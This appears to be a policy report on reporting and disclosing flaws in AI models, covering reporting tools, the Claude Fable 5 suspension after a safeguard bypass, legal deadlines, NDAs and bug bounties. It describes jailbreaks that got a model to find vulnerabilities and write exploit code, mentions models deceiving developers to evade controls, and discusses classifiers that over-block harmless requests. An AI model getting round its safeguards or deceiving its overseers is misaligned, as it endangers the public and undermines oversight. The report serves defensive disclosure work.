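At the end, the reporter downloads a file that other organizations' software can read. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI selects that model's developer and other likely recipients, and the reporter decides which of them should get the report. The tool doesn't have to keep a copy. Longpre and colleagues chose this design partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

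When the tool launched on July 1, 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivers reports only to a few organizations that have agreed to take them, although the paper describes a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. For the rest, the tool produces a list of recipients and a file for the reporter to send. This saves time, but the reporter still has to find each company's channel and may have to copy the answers into its form.

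Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets more flaws fixed. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. That research should count how many recipients open a case after receiving a FLARE-AI report, since sending a report to more recipients won't help if they don't respond, as xAI did not respond to Barton-Cooper's.

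### What CERT/CC does with an AI report

FLARE-AI's most developed connection is to CERT/CC. Reports sent there enter VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to discuss a flaw with its finder and the affected vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and a separate AI security team at the same institute review each report. If a report warrants further action, they arrange disclosure with the developers and the companies that build the model into their products. They can also issue a CVE identifier and a public vulnerability note.

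Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute, points out that a reporter may notice a problem in one system without checking whether other vendors share it. CERT/CC can check this. McIlvenny coauthored the FLARE-AI paper, so her support for the tool isn't independent, but CERT/CC already had relevant experience, having published a note in April 2025 on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. CERT/CC can use a note to warn everyone about a jailbreak even if the jailbreak doesn't meet the CVE program's narrower definition of a vulnerability.

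CERT/CC can bring vendors together, but it can't make them fix anything. Its staff also specialize in computer security, so they could assess a report of a hijacked email agent themselves, but they would need outside experts to tell whether a jailbroken model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

CISA is also changing how it takes vulnerability reports. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* describes VINCE as a platform that Carnegie Mellon hosts and CISA sponsors. VINCE takes anonymous reports, though an anonymous reporter can play only a limited part in the later discussion. CISA has since built its own platform, VINCE-NT. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* gave September 17, 2026, as the launch date and said that anyone who wants CISA to act must use VINCE-NT after November 17. People can still reach CERT/CC through VINCE. A report that goes from FLARE-AI to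 VINCE may therefore not reach CISA, and a reporter who wants to reach both organizations should also file through VINCE-NT.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report to the White House about an AI model led the US government to restrict the model within about a day. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and met no objection.

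Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. The public record doesn't show when Amazon first told Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem before Amazon called officials.

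On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals, including many of Anthropic's own employees, from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

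The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after adding the classifier that blocks the reported technique. The suspension had lasted nearly three weeks.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government gave national security as its public reason. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The same article relays a Semafor report that officials suspected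 a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. If they were right, the case for acting quickly was much stronger than the Amazon report alone would suggest.

Anthropic cited its tests on weaker models as evidence that the report exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic explained the gap in its safeguards by saying that the Amazon technique got through only requests within this margin, where the worst result was help with routine defensive work.

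Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a coauthor of the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "misguided" and argued that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defense. Anthropic's classifier stopped the reported technique but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which partly supports her argument.

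Moussouris provides the best outside evidence on the technical question, because she appears to have been the only independent expert who had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and she could judge only the report, not whatever else the government knew. Kahn reports that an open letter against the controls had about 100 signatures from security professionals by June 15. The letter adds less evidence than 100 independent reviews of the report would, since Moussouris says her fellow signers had not seen it. They could still judge the letter's broader claim that other models were already finding flaws and writing attack code.

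Anthropic and the officials asked different questions about severity. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak had produced and whether an attacker could get it elsewhere. Officials seem to have been concerned with the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. From that point of view, even a minor bypass is alarming in a very capable model, because nobody knows what else it might allow. Both questions are reasonable. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale based mostly on its own question, and wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". To agree on a scale before June, the two sides would have had to settle which question mattered.

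A proper reporting route could have helped even without a scale. Amazon phoned senior officials with its report, although the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff to test it. The Center examined Fable 5's safeguards during the suspension, and according to Anthropic, the Center's researchers considered both the old and new versions extraordinarily strong. If the report had gone to the Center first, the government could have compared Fable 5 with other models before deciding, and given Anthropic the details and a deadline. Officials might still have made the same decision, but they would have had better evidence for it.

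Neither remedy would have removed the distrust between the two sides. Axios describes the episode as part of a long battle between the administration and Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the order, according to CyberScoop. The choice of reviewer also caused trouble. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw Moussouris as a partisan opponent. A developer and a government would do better to agree on several reviewers before a dispute arises.

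Anthropic has since promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks, to let the government test the safeguards it builds in response, and to have staff monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to report, at least until developers and the government share a scale for rating them.

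### Legal deadlines

No general law set a deadline for Anthropic to tell a government about the Amazon finding, because such laws mostly cover events that have already caused harm. The table lists the main deadlines in two US states and the European Union.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover a flaw nobody has exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally no |
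| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Generally no |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since September 11, 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe security incident, in a product | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours | No, but companies may report one voluntarily |

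California's list of critical safety incidents includes deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Even if nobody is injured, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That could cover a flaw before anyone exploits it. A jailbreak that an outsider demonstrates but nobody misuses would not normally qualify. New York's act defines incidents in much the same way but gives companies less time to report them.

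The European code is voluntary, though it helps signatories show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, ten days for deaths, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a slow investigation can delay the report.

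The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest of the four to ordinary vulnerability reporting. It covers products with digital elements, such as a phone app or a desktop program, and covers online services only where the product depends on them, so a chatbot that exists only as a website may not be covered. The invented email assistant also had a phone app with the same flaw, and staff finished searching the logs at 18:00 on Monday. If they had found a real attack on a European customer, the company would have had until 18:00 on Tuesday to send the first warning. They found none, so the company did not have to report to the authorities.

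From December 11, 2027, the same act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains the component, even if no one has exploited the vulnerability. A downloaded AI model built into an app could well count as a component. It is less clear whether a model that the app reaches over the internet would count, or whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the act.

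A company that discloses only what the law requires will therefore say nothing about most reports from outsiders. It can set a stricter rule, such as telling a government testing body within 24 hours of confirming a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and set priorities for repairs. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on July 14, a month after the Fable 5 order. The White House (2026) said at the launch that it was already taking in vulnerabilities and deciding which to handle first. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists Gold Eagle's members as the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Treasury, the defense and homeland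 security departments, CISA and the National Security Agency.

In mid-August, CISA and the Treasury added software to process reports in bulk. It takes in reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE. The software is needed because AI models find software flaws faster than people can sort them, and several models may report the same flaw.

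The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is mainly for vulnerabilities that AI finds in software, rather than vulnerabilities in AI. The White House announcement mentions software, networks and critical infrastructure, but not jailbreaks. In guidance that the law firm Wiley quotes in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional vulnerabilities. A flaw in an AI company's login page fits that system easily, but neither the announcement nor the guidance describes how to report a jailbreak like Amazon's. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse, but that doesn't mean the clearinghouse will handle reports about Anthropic's models.

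Experts also think the government has overstated what Gold Eagle can do for software, though they think it could help organizations decide what to repair first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the government and most private organizations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can remove duplicate reports and confirm a flaw, but the vendor still needs someone to write the fix.

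The government could close the gap for AI models without building anything new. Gold Eagle could forward reports about a model's safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests such safeguards. Gold Eagle could also publish a rule for when the Center notifies the White House.

### A proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to grade jailbreaks and coordinate their disclosure. It would accept reports all year from outsiders whose identity it had checked, and bring in specialists to assess dangerous answers. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterward, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund supported by the developers, and release figures on how often each model fails and how long repairs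 take.

CERT/CC already does part of this for software, including the shared notice and the embargo. The grading, the reward and the figures for each model would be new. The figures may be the most valuable part, because customers and governments could use them to compare developers' repair times, which only the developers can see now.

The plan has some difficulties. The organization would also host shared data for training classifiers, so it would hold the kind of material that FLARE-AI's designers avoided storing. It could reduce the danger by storing jailbreak methods separately from the harmful answers and deleting the answers once experts had graded them. Money from developers would make the organization partly dependent on the companies it grades, unless they committed several years of funding in advance. An embargo that ends when the developer releases a fix doesn't suit models whose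 weights people have downloaded, because the old copies stay vulnerable. For those models, the organization might have to withhold the method indefinitely and disclose only that the jailbreak exists.

Developers would take part voluntarily, and the Fable 5 suspension may have made them more reluctant to join. A company that expects a government to shut its model down within a day of hearing about a jailbreak has a strong reason not to join a system that sends every serious report to the government. Before such an organization opens, governments would need to say what they will do with its notices. They could promise to test a reported jailbreak and hear the developer's reply before restricting a model, unless attackers are already using the jailbreak.

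## Legal protection, confidentiality and publication of findings

A researcher who plans to attack an AI product needs to know whether the company might sue her and whether she may publish what she finds. The company's terms should make both clear, even if it doesn't pay for reports. Many companies' terms are clearer about ordinary security flaws than about jailbreaks.

### What a safe harbor covers

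Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action, for security research on its websites, apps and other systems. Researchers must stay out of other people's accounts, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and never demand payment as a condition of disclosing it. Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide who has acted in good faith, but it generally presumes good faith in people who follow the rules. It invites questions before testing starts, so a researcher who is unsure can describe her plan and keep the reply.

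Anthropic's promise not to sue researchers doesn't mention closing their accounts, which may worry people who study chatbots for a living more than a lawsuit would. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, who can bring charges whether or not the company complains. Anthropic will reveal a researcher's name if a court orders it to.

Other companies remain free to sue as well. Anthropic excludes systems that its contractors and service providers run, even those under an Anthropic web address. This limit matters more for AI agents, because they work inside other companies' services. In the invented case of the leaking email assistant, the researcher's test messages may have passed through another firm's mail servers, and the assistant's maker can't promise that this firm won't sue her.

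Legal protection for jailbreak research is even weaker. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from its disclosure policy, yet asks people to email it any jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them. It made a similar request in its security bounty rules of May 2026. A person can supply that detail only by getting a model to break its rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbors may not clearly apply where the security program excludes jailbreaks. They cite no lawsuit over a jailbreak, so the legal risk may be small, but it could still stop a university or an employer from approving the work.

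Participants in Anthropic's invitation-only program for biological jailbreaks have clearer permission because the company gives them a special version of the model for authorized attacks.

Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. Together that is about 54 of the 168 policies they collected, or roughly one in five of all 264 vendors. The true number may be higher, because the researchers identified clauses by their headings. But they counted any form of the clause, so some of the 54 probably have the same gap for jailbreaks as Anthropic's. Of the policies that don't mention AI, 36% require researchers to comply with the law, but three-quarters of those don't specify which law.

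A company could close most of the gap in a few sentences by stating that the promise covers jailbreak testing, listing what testers must not do, and agreeing not to close the accounts of people who follow the rules.

### Embargoes and confidentiality agreements

An embargo delays publication for a limited time, traditionally a few months, and the researcher can usually warn other affected companies privately in the meantime. Under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), she may need the company's permission to disclose the vulnerability, however much time has passed.

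Anthropic and OpenAI use NDAs in their invited programs for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants reveal only that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without consent, they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the safeguards, models or test questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the round that opened in April 2026, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI says participants in the permanent program that replaced it also sign an NDA. The table compares these terms with those of Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them.

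| Term | Anthropic, biological | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Required | Required | None |
| Publishing the finding | Only with consent | Only with consent | Allowed, once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Publishing after a fix | Still needs consent | Still needs consent | Allowed on the same terms |
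| Telling other affected developers | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

The NDA in Anthropic's biological program is also one-sided. Anthropic may store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely, but participants must keep their own work confidential.

The open channel also has a weakness, because agreeing on timing protects researchers only if the company eventually agrees to a date. In its ordinary security programs, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline for sending it. Without a deadline, a slow enough company can delay publication for as long as an NDA would.

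Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form, outside the invited program, for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they write that people who won't sign an NDA, or whom the programs turn down, have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological, chemical or similar weapons. However, the form does not cover chemical weapons, and being able to report a jailbreak does not imply permission to look for one.

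### The dispute over lasting secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Anyone who learns of a working jailbreak before the developer blocks it can use it right away. Even after the fix, a small change may get the method past the new filter, or it may still work on another company's model. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The harmful answers a jailbreak produces also stay dangerous after any fix. The test questions need protection too, because OpenAI's participants had to get a model to answer five set questions, and publishing those questions would show attackers what experts think is worth asking.

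Some readers of a published method would be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can design explosives and plan attacks.

Secrecy gives less protection when a method is easy for others to find. According to the same article, research by one of its two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A confidentiality agreement with one finder does little to stop someone else from finding jailbreaks like these, but it is more useful for a method that took an expert months to find.

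Some of the harm from secrecy falls on other defenders. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the other companies can't fix it, and governments can't prepare for it, until they hear of it. Anthropic itself argued in an older statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and their remedies. Secrecy also keeps customers and lawmakers from learning how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than the public. The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks supports their conclusion, because a general account of a jailbreak that no longer works gives an attacker little help but could embarrass the developer.

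NDAs may also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". One commenter on OpenAI's biological bounty wrote that the work was well within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Others post their jailbreaks on X. This evidence is thin, because forum comments don't show how many qualified people stayed away, and some of those who post on X want the attention and would post under any terms. A developer could learn more by asking people why they abandoned their applications.

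Anthropic has already relaxed one set of confidentiality terms, for the roughly 50 organizations testing its Mythos model. It first required them to keep their discoveries private, then let them share findings about software flaws and threats with others if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* links the change to criticism that the secrecy left smaller organizations exposed. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had privately pressed for it. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that the partners themselves had asked for the confidentiality agreements. Flaws in ordinary software are an easier case than biological weapons, but the criticism of secrecy was much the same in both.

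### Terms between secrecy and full publication

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would permanently cover harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers without asking permission.

It is hard to decide what counts as a "high level" summary. A researcher might name the model, the type of weakness, the number of successes and the dates of the report and the fix. But if the jailbreak depends on one surprising idea, a single sentence could disclose it. OpenAI made the same point about software flaws when it wrote that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". The researcher and the company could agree on the summary's wording when the company confirms the report, before either has a reason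 to rush or stall.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has tried publishing even less. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, the team published the vendor, the affected product, the filing date and the deadline within about a week of each report, but no technical details. A similar notice for jailbreaks would let the public count reports and spot overdue ones without learning anything about the method. It might also encourage people to attack the named model, but many people already attack the leading models.

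The exceptions for governments and other developers also need limits, because a full prompt sent to a dozen recipients may leak. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes how OpenAI suggests choosing recipients when there is a critical flaw in widely used software. An organization qualifies for early notice if it is well placed to protect others, needs time to prepare and can keep the information confidential. It then receives only the details it needs for its part in the response. For a biological jailbreak, another developer would need the method to test its own model. A government office might need only the severity and the affected models, unless it planned to test the jailbreak itself.

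### How deadlines work and why 90 days became customary

A deadline keeps a slow company from extending an embargo indefinitely. Project Zero, which did much to make deadlines normal, was concerned about how long vendors took to develop and release patches (Project Zero, 2019). It gave each vendor 90 days from the day of the report and then published the details, even if no patch existed.

Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. For bugs filed and fixed after October 1, 2014, the figure was 95%. Both percentages leave out unfixed bugs, which makes the results look better than they were. Project Zero's 2019 figures are more complete. Between February 2015, when the team began allowing a 14-day grace period, and July 2019, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the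 other 60, about 3%, without a patch.

Project Zero's 90-day window put pressure on vendors but gave most of them enough time to finish a fix. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that Project Zero made the window automatic in January 2020 and that several teams soon followed, including Facebook's internal researchers that September.

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13 that Project Zero will cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Her main reason is that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner.

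Suppose an attacker has a 0.05% chance each day of rediscovering a flaw that a vendor is still fixing. The chance of rediscovery is 1.5% over 30 days (1 − 0.9995^30) and 4.4% over 90 days, so the longer wait adds little risk. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.5%, these chances rise to 14% and 36%.

A shorter deadline helps only if vendors respond by releasing fixes sooner. If the deadline is 30 days and a vendor needs 60 regardless, its users will be exposed for 30 days with the details public. Vendors raised this concern with Project Zero and said an impossible deadline might lead some of them to stop trying. They also feared having to fix Project Zero's bugs before worse ones that had no deadline. The team therefore chose to lower the limit in steps.

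### Flaws that AI companies report to others

Anthropic and OpenAI also find flaws in other people's software, often with their own models, and each has a policy for reporting them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's announcement, cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed limit. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but may publish without it, for example if the vendor doesn't respond or "has not acted with appropriate diligence".

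| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | No fixed time |
| If attackers are using the flaw | Separate Google policy | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| Extra wait for full details after a patch | None | Usually 30 days | No fixed time |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the full rules. Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on January 4, 2027. If the maintainer doesn't reply by January 19, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. It aims to disclose the flaw publicly on February 3, though a maintainer who is making progress may get until February 17. If the maintainer releases a patch early, on January 24, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but will normally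 hold back the full technical details until February 23 to give people time to install it.

Project Zero disagrees with two of these choices. Silvanovich argues that delaying publication after a patch no longer protects users, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. She also rejects deadlines based on severity, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Under Anthropic's approach, a maintainer can also gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as medium, since Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree. The argument for severity-based deadlines is that volunteers who maintain free software can't fix everything in a month and should start with the worst flaws.

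Many maintainers are already behind on patching. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Some reports were probably recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every patch. But some serious reports had passed their 90-day deadline, and Anthropic gave those maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws had already gone unpatched past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

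Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose fix requires changing a technical standard. In those cases it agrees on a schedule with the vendor. The new limits also don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them.

### Thirty days for a developer's own model

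Anthropic's 30-day rule doesn't apply to reports about its own systems. Under its policy for those reports, Anthropic promises to acknowledge them within three business days and make its best efforts after that, but sets no publication deadline. A maintainer who gets a critical report from Anthropic could fairly ask whether Anthropic would accept the same terms for a jailbreak of Claude.

The developer of a hosted model has some advantages over a software vendor. It can change the model or its filters on its own servers, so users don't have to install anything. Attackers also have no patch to reverse-engineer, though they can keep sending prompts to see what still works.

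The Fable 5 suspension suggests that 30 days is often enough to block a known technique, since Anthropic had its new classifier ready 18 days after the government's order. But Anthropic was losing business every day the model was offline, and it was working closely with the government and Amazon on a single narrow finding. Those conditions were unusual, and a safety team with forty open reports would be slower.

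Other jailbreaks would not be fixed by the deadline. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic allows for jailbreaks that have no quick fix, and retraining alone can take more than a month, as it did for the invented email assistant. No deadline would be long enough to fix the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Whether a 30-day deadline is feasible depends on what it requires. A developer could usually promise to block the reported technique and its close variants by then, and to publish a short notice with the affected model, the severity and the state of the repair. It could not promise to fix the underlying weakness. Project Zero automatically publishes the full method for software flaws, but doing the same for an unfixed biological jailbreak would be reckless.

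Project Zero's staff often had to contact vendors several times to agree on whether a bug was fixed, so the team now publishes on a set date without settling the question first. A developer could likewise publish the short notice on a set date and withhold the method until a retest confirms the fix. If the fix ran late, the developer could allow itself the 14-day extension that Anthropic offers to others, provided that it announced the delay and gave the reason.

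## Paying for reports through bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reporting channel that pays for reports. The company still has to reproduce, rate and fix each flaw, but it also has to decide how much to pay for each report and who gets the money. Some of the earliest AI bounties looked for bias. Longpre and colleagues recount that Twitter ran one in 2021 on its photo-cropping algorithm, and that the group Queer in AI later ran one on bias against queer people. OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 that paid $200 to $20,000 but excluded the model's own behavior (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and few companies pay for jailbreaks even now.

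### Designing a bounty

A company first has to decide who may take part. Anyone can submit to a public program, so it reaches people the company doesn't know, but also many who have nothing useful to report. An invited program gets fewer reports but lets the company give participants things it would not give the public. Anthropic, for example, gives the people it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to its latest model for authorized attacks. One of the program's stated aims is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, which would be hard to do with strangers whose attempts look like everyone else's traffic. But talented people without a track record may not get in. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, suggests letting unproven applicants demonstrate their methods in a test environment first.

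The next choice is whether the program is ongoing or time-limited. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) includes this choice in a list it reproduces from the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that studies harm from AI. An ongoing program suits a product that changes every week. A short campaign draws attention to one new feature or safeguard, and it can run before release, when problems are easiest to fix. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack a safeguard the company had not yet deployed. Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could earn Microsoft's rewards.

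The company then has to define which reports earn a reward, and it may want some reports that it won't pay for. Microsoft does not pay for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for extracting a system prompt, but it may still publicly thank someone whose unpaid report leads to a fix. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for hosting software projects, sends branded merchandise instead of money when a report shows no significant security impact but leads to a change in code or documentation.

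Companies set bounty amounts in different ways. GitHub pays a fixed sum for each severity level. Microsoft uses a table that combines the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. Google and OpenAI start with a base amount and multiply it for good reports. One reason to pay more for quality is that, according to OpenAI, a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are, so a jailbreak that gets partial answers can still earn something.

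Most programs pay only the first person to report a flaw. Otherwise a company would pay repeatedly for the same information, and one finder could share a bug with friends who each collect a reward. But a researcher can do weeks of good work and earn nothing because someone else filed a day earlier. The first-report rule is also harder to apply to AI flaws, as Google has pointed out about jailbreaks. Microsoft's Copilot terms exclude patterns of vulnerability for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic pays only for "novel" universal jailbreaks but keeps earlier ones confidential, so a participant cannot check beforehand whether hers is new. A company that rejects a duplicate could at least give the reporter the date of the earlier report.

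In all the main AI bug bounty programs, the company that pays for reports also judges them. Anthropic and Microsoft both reserve sole discretion. Google used to have separate reward tables for security flaws and abuse. SecurityWeek reports that a single panel now reviews each AI report and pays the highest amount available under either table, so a researcher loses nothing by choosing the wrong category.

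### What the main programs pay

The table gives the top rewards in the programs that cover AI products at the largest developers.

| Program | Who may take part | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Anyone | Unauthorized access to data or functions | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Hijacked agents, evaded account bans, leaked reasoning information | $7,500 |
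| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | New universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Anyone | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft Copilot Bounty | Anyone | Security flaws in the consumer Copilot | $30,000 |

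OpenAI's top bug bounty payout rose to $172,000 in November 2026, of which $72,000 comes from bonuses. The other $100,000 is the base award for an exceptional critical finding, which has not changed since March 2025, when it rose from $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. More researchers will benefit from the changes to lower awards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical but unexceptional flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base award of up to $30,000.

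OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision, and promised to pay the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. This was fair to people who had just reported something. It also gives researchers less reason to hold on to their findings, and leave flaws open, while they wait for a company to raise its rates.

OpenAI's safety program pays much less. It pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for biological jailbreaks from $25,000 to $50,000, and it may pay smaller sums for partial success. Anthropic has also raised its top payment for a universal jailbreak, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and then to $35,000.

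Google's figures come from the program it opened in October 2025. The program uses the same multipliers as Google's other reward programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The base amount depends on the product and the flaw. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search and up to $15,000 in a standard one.

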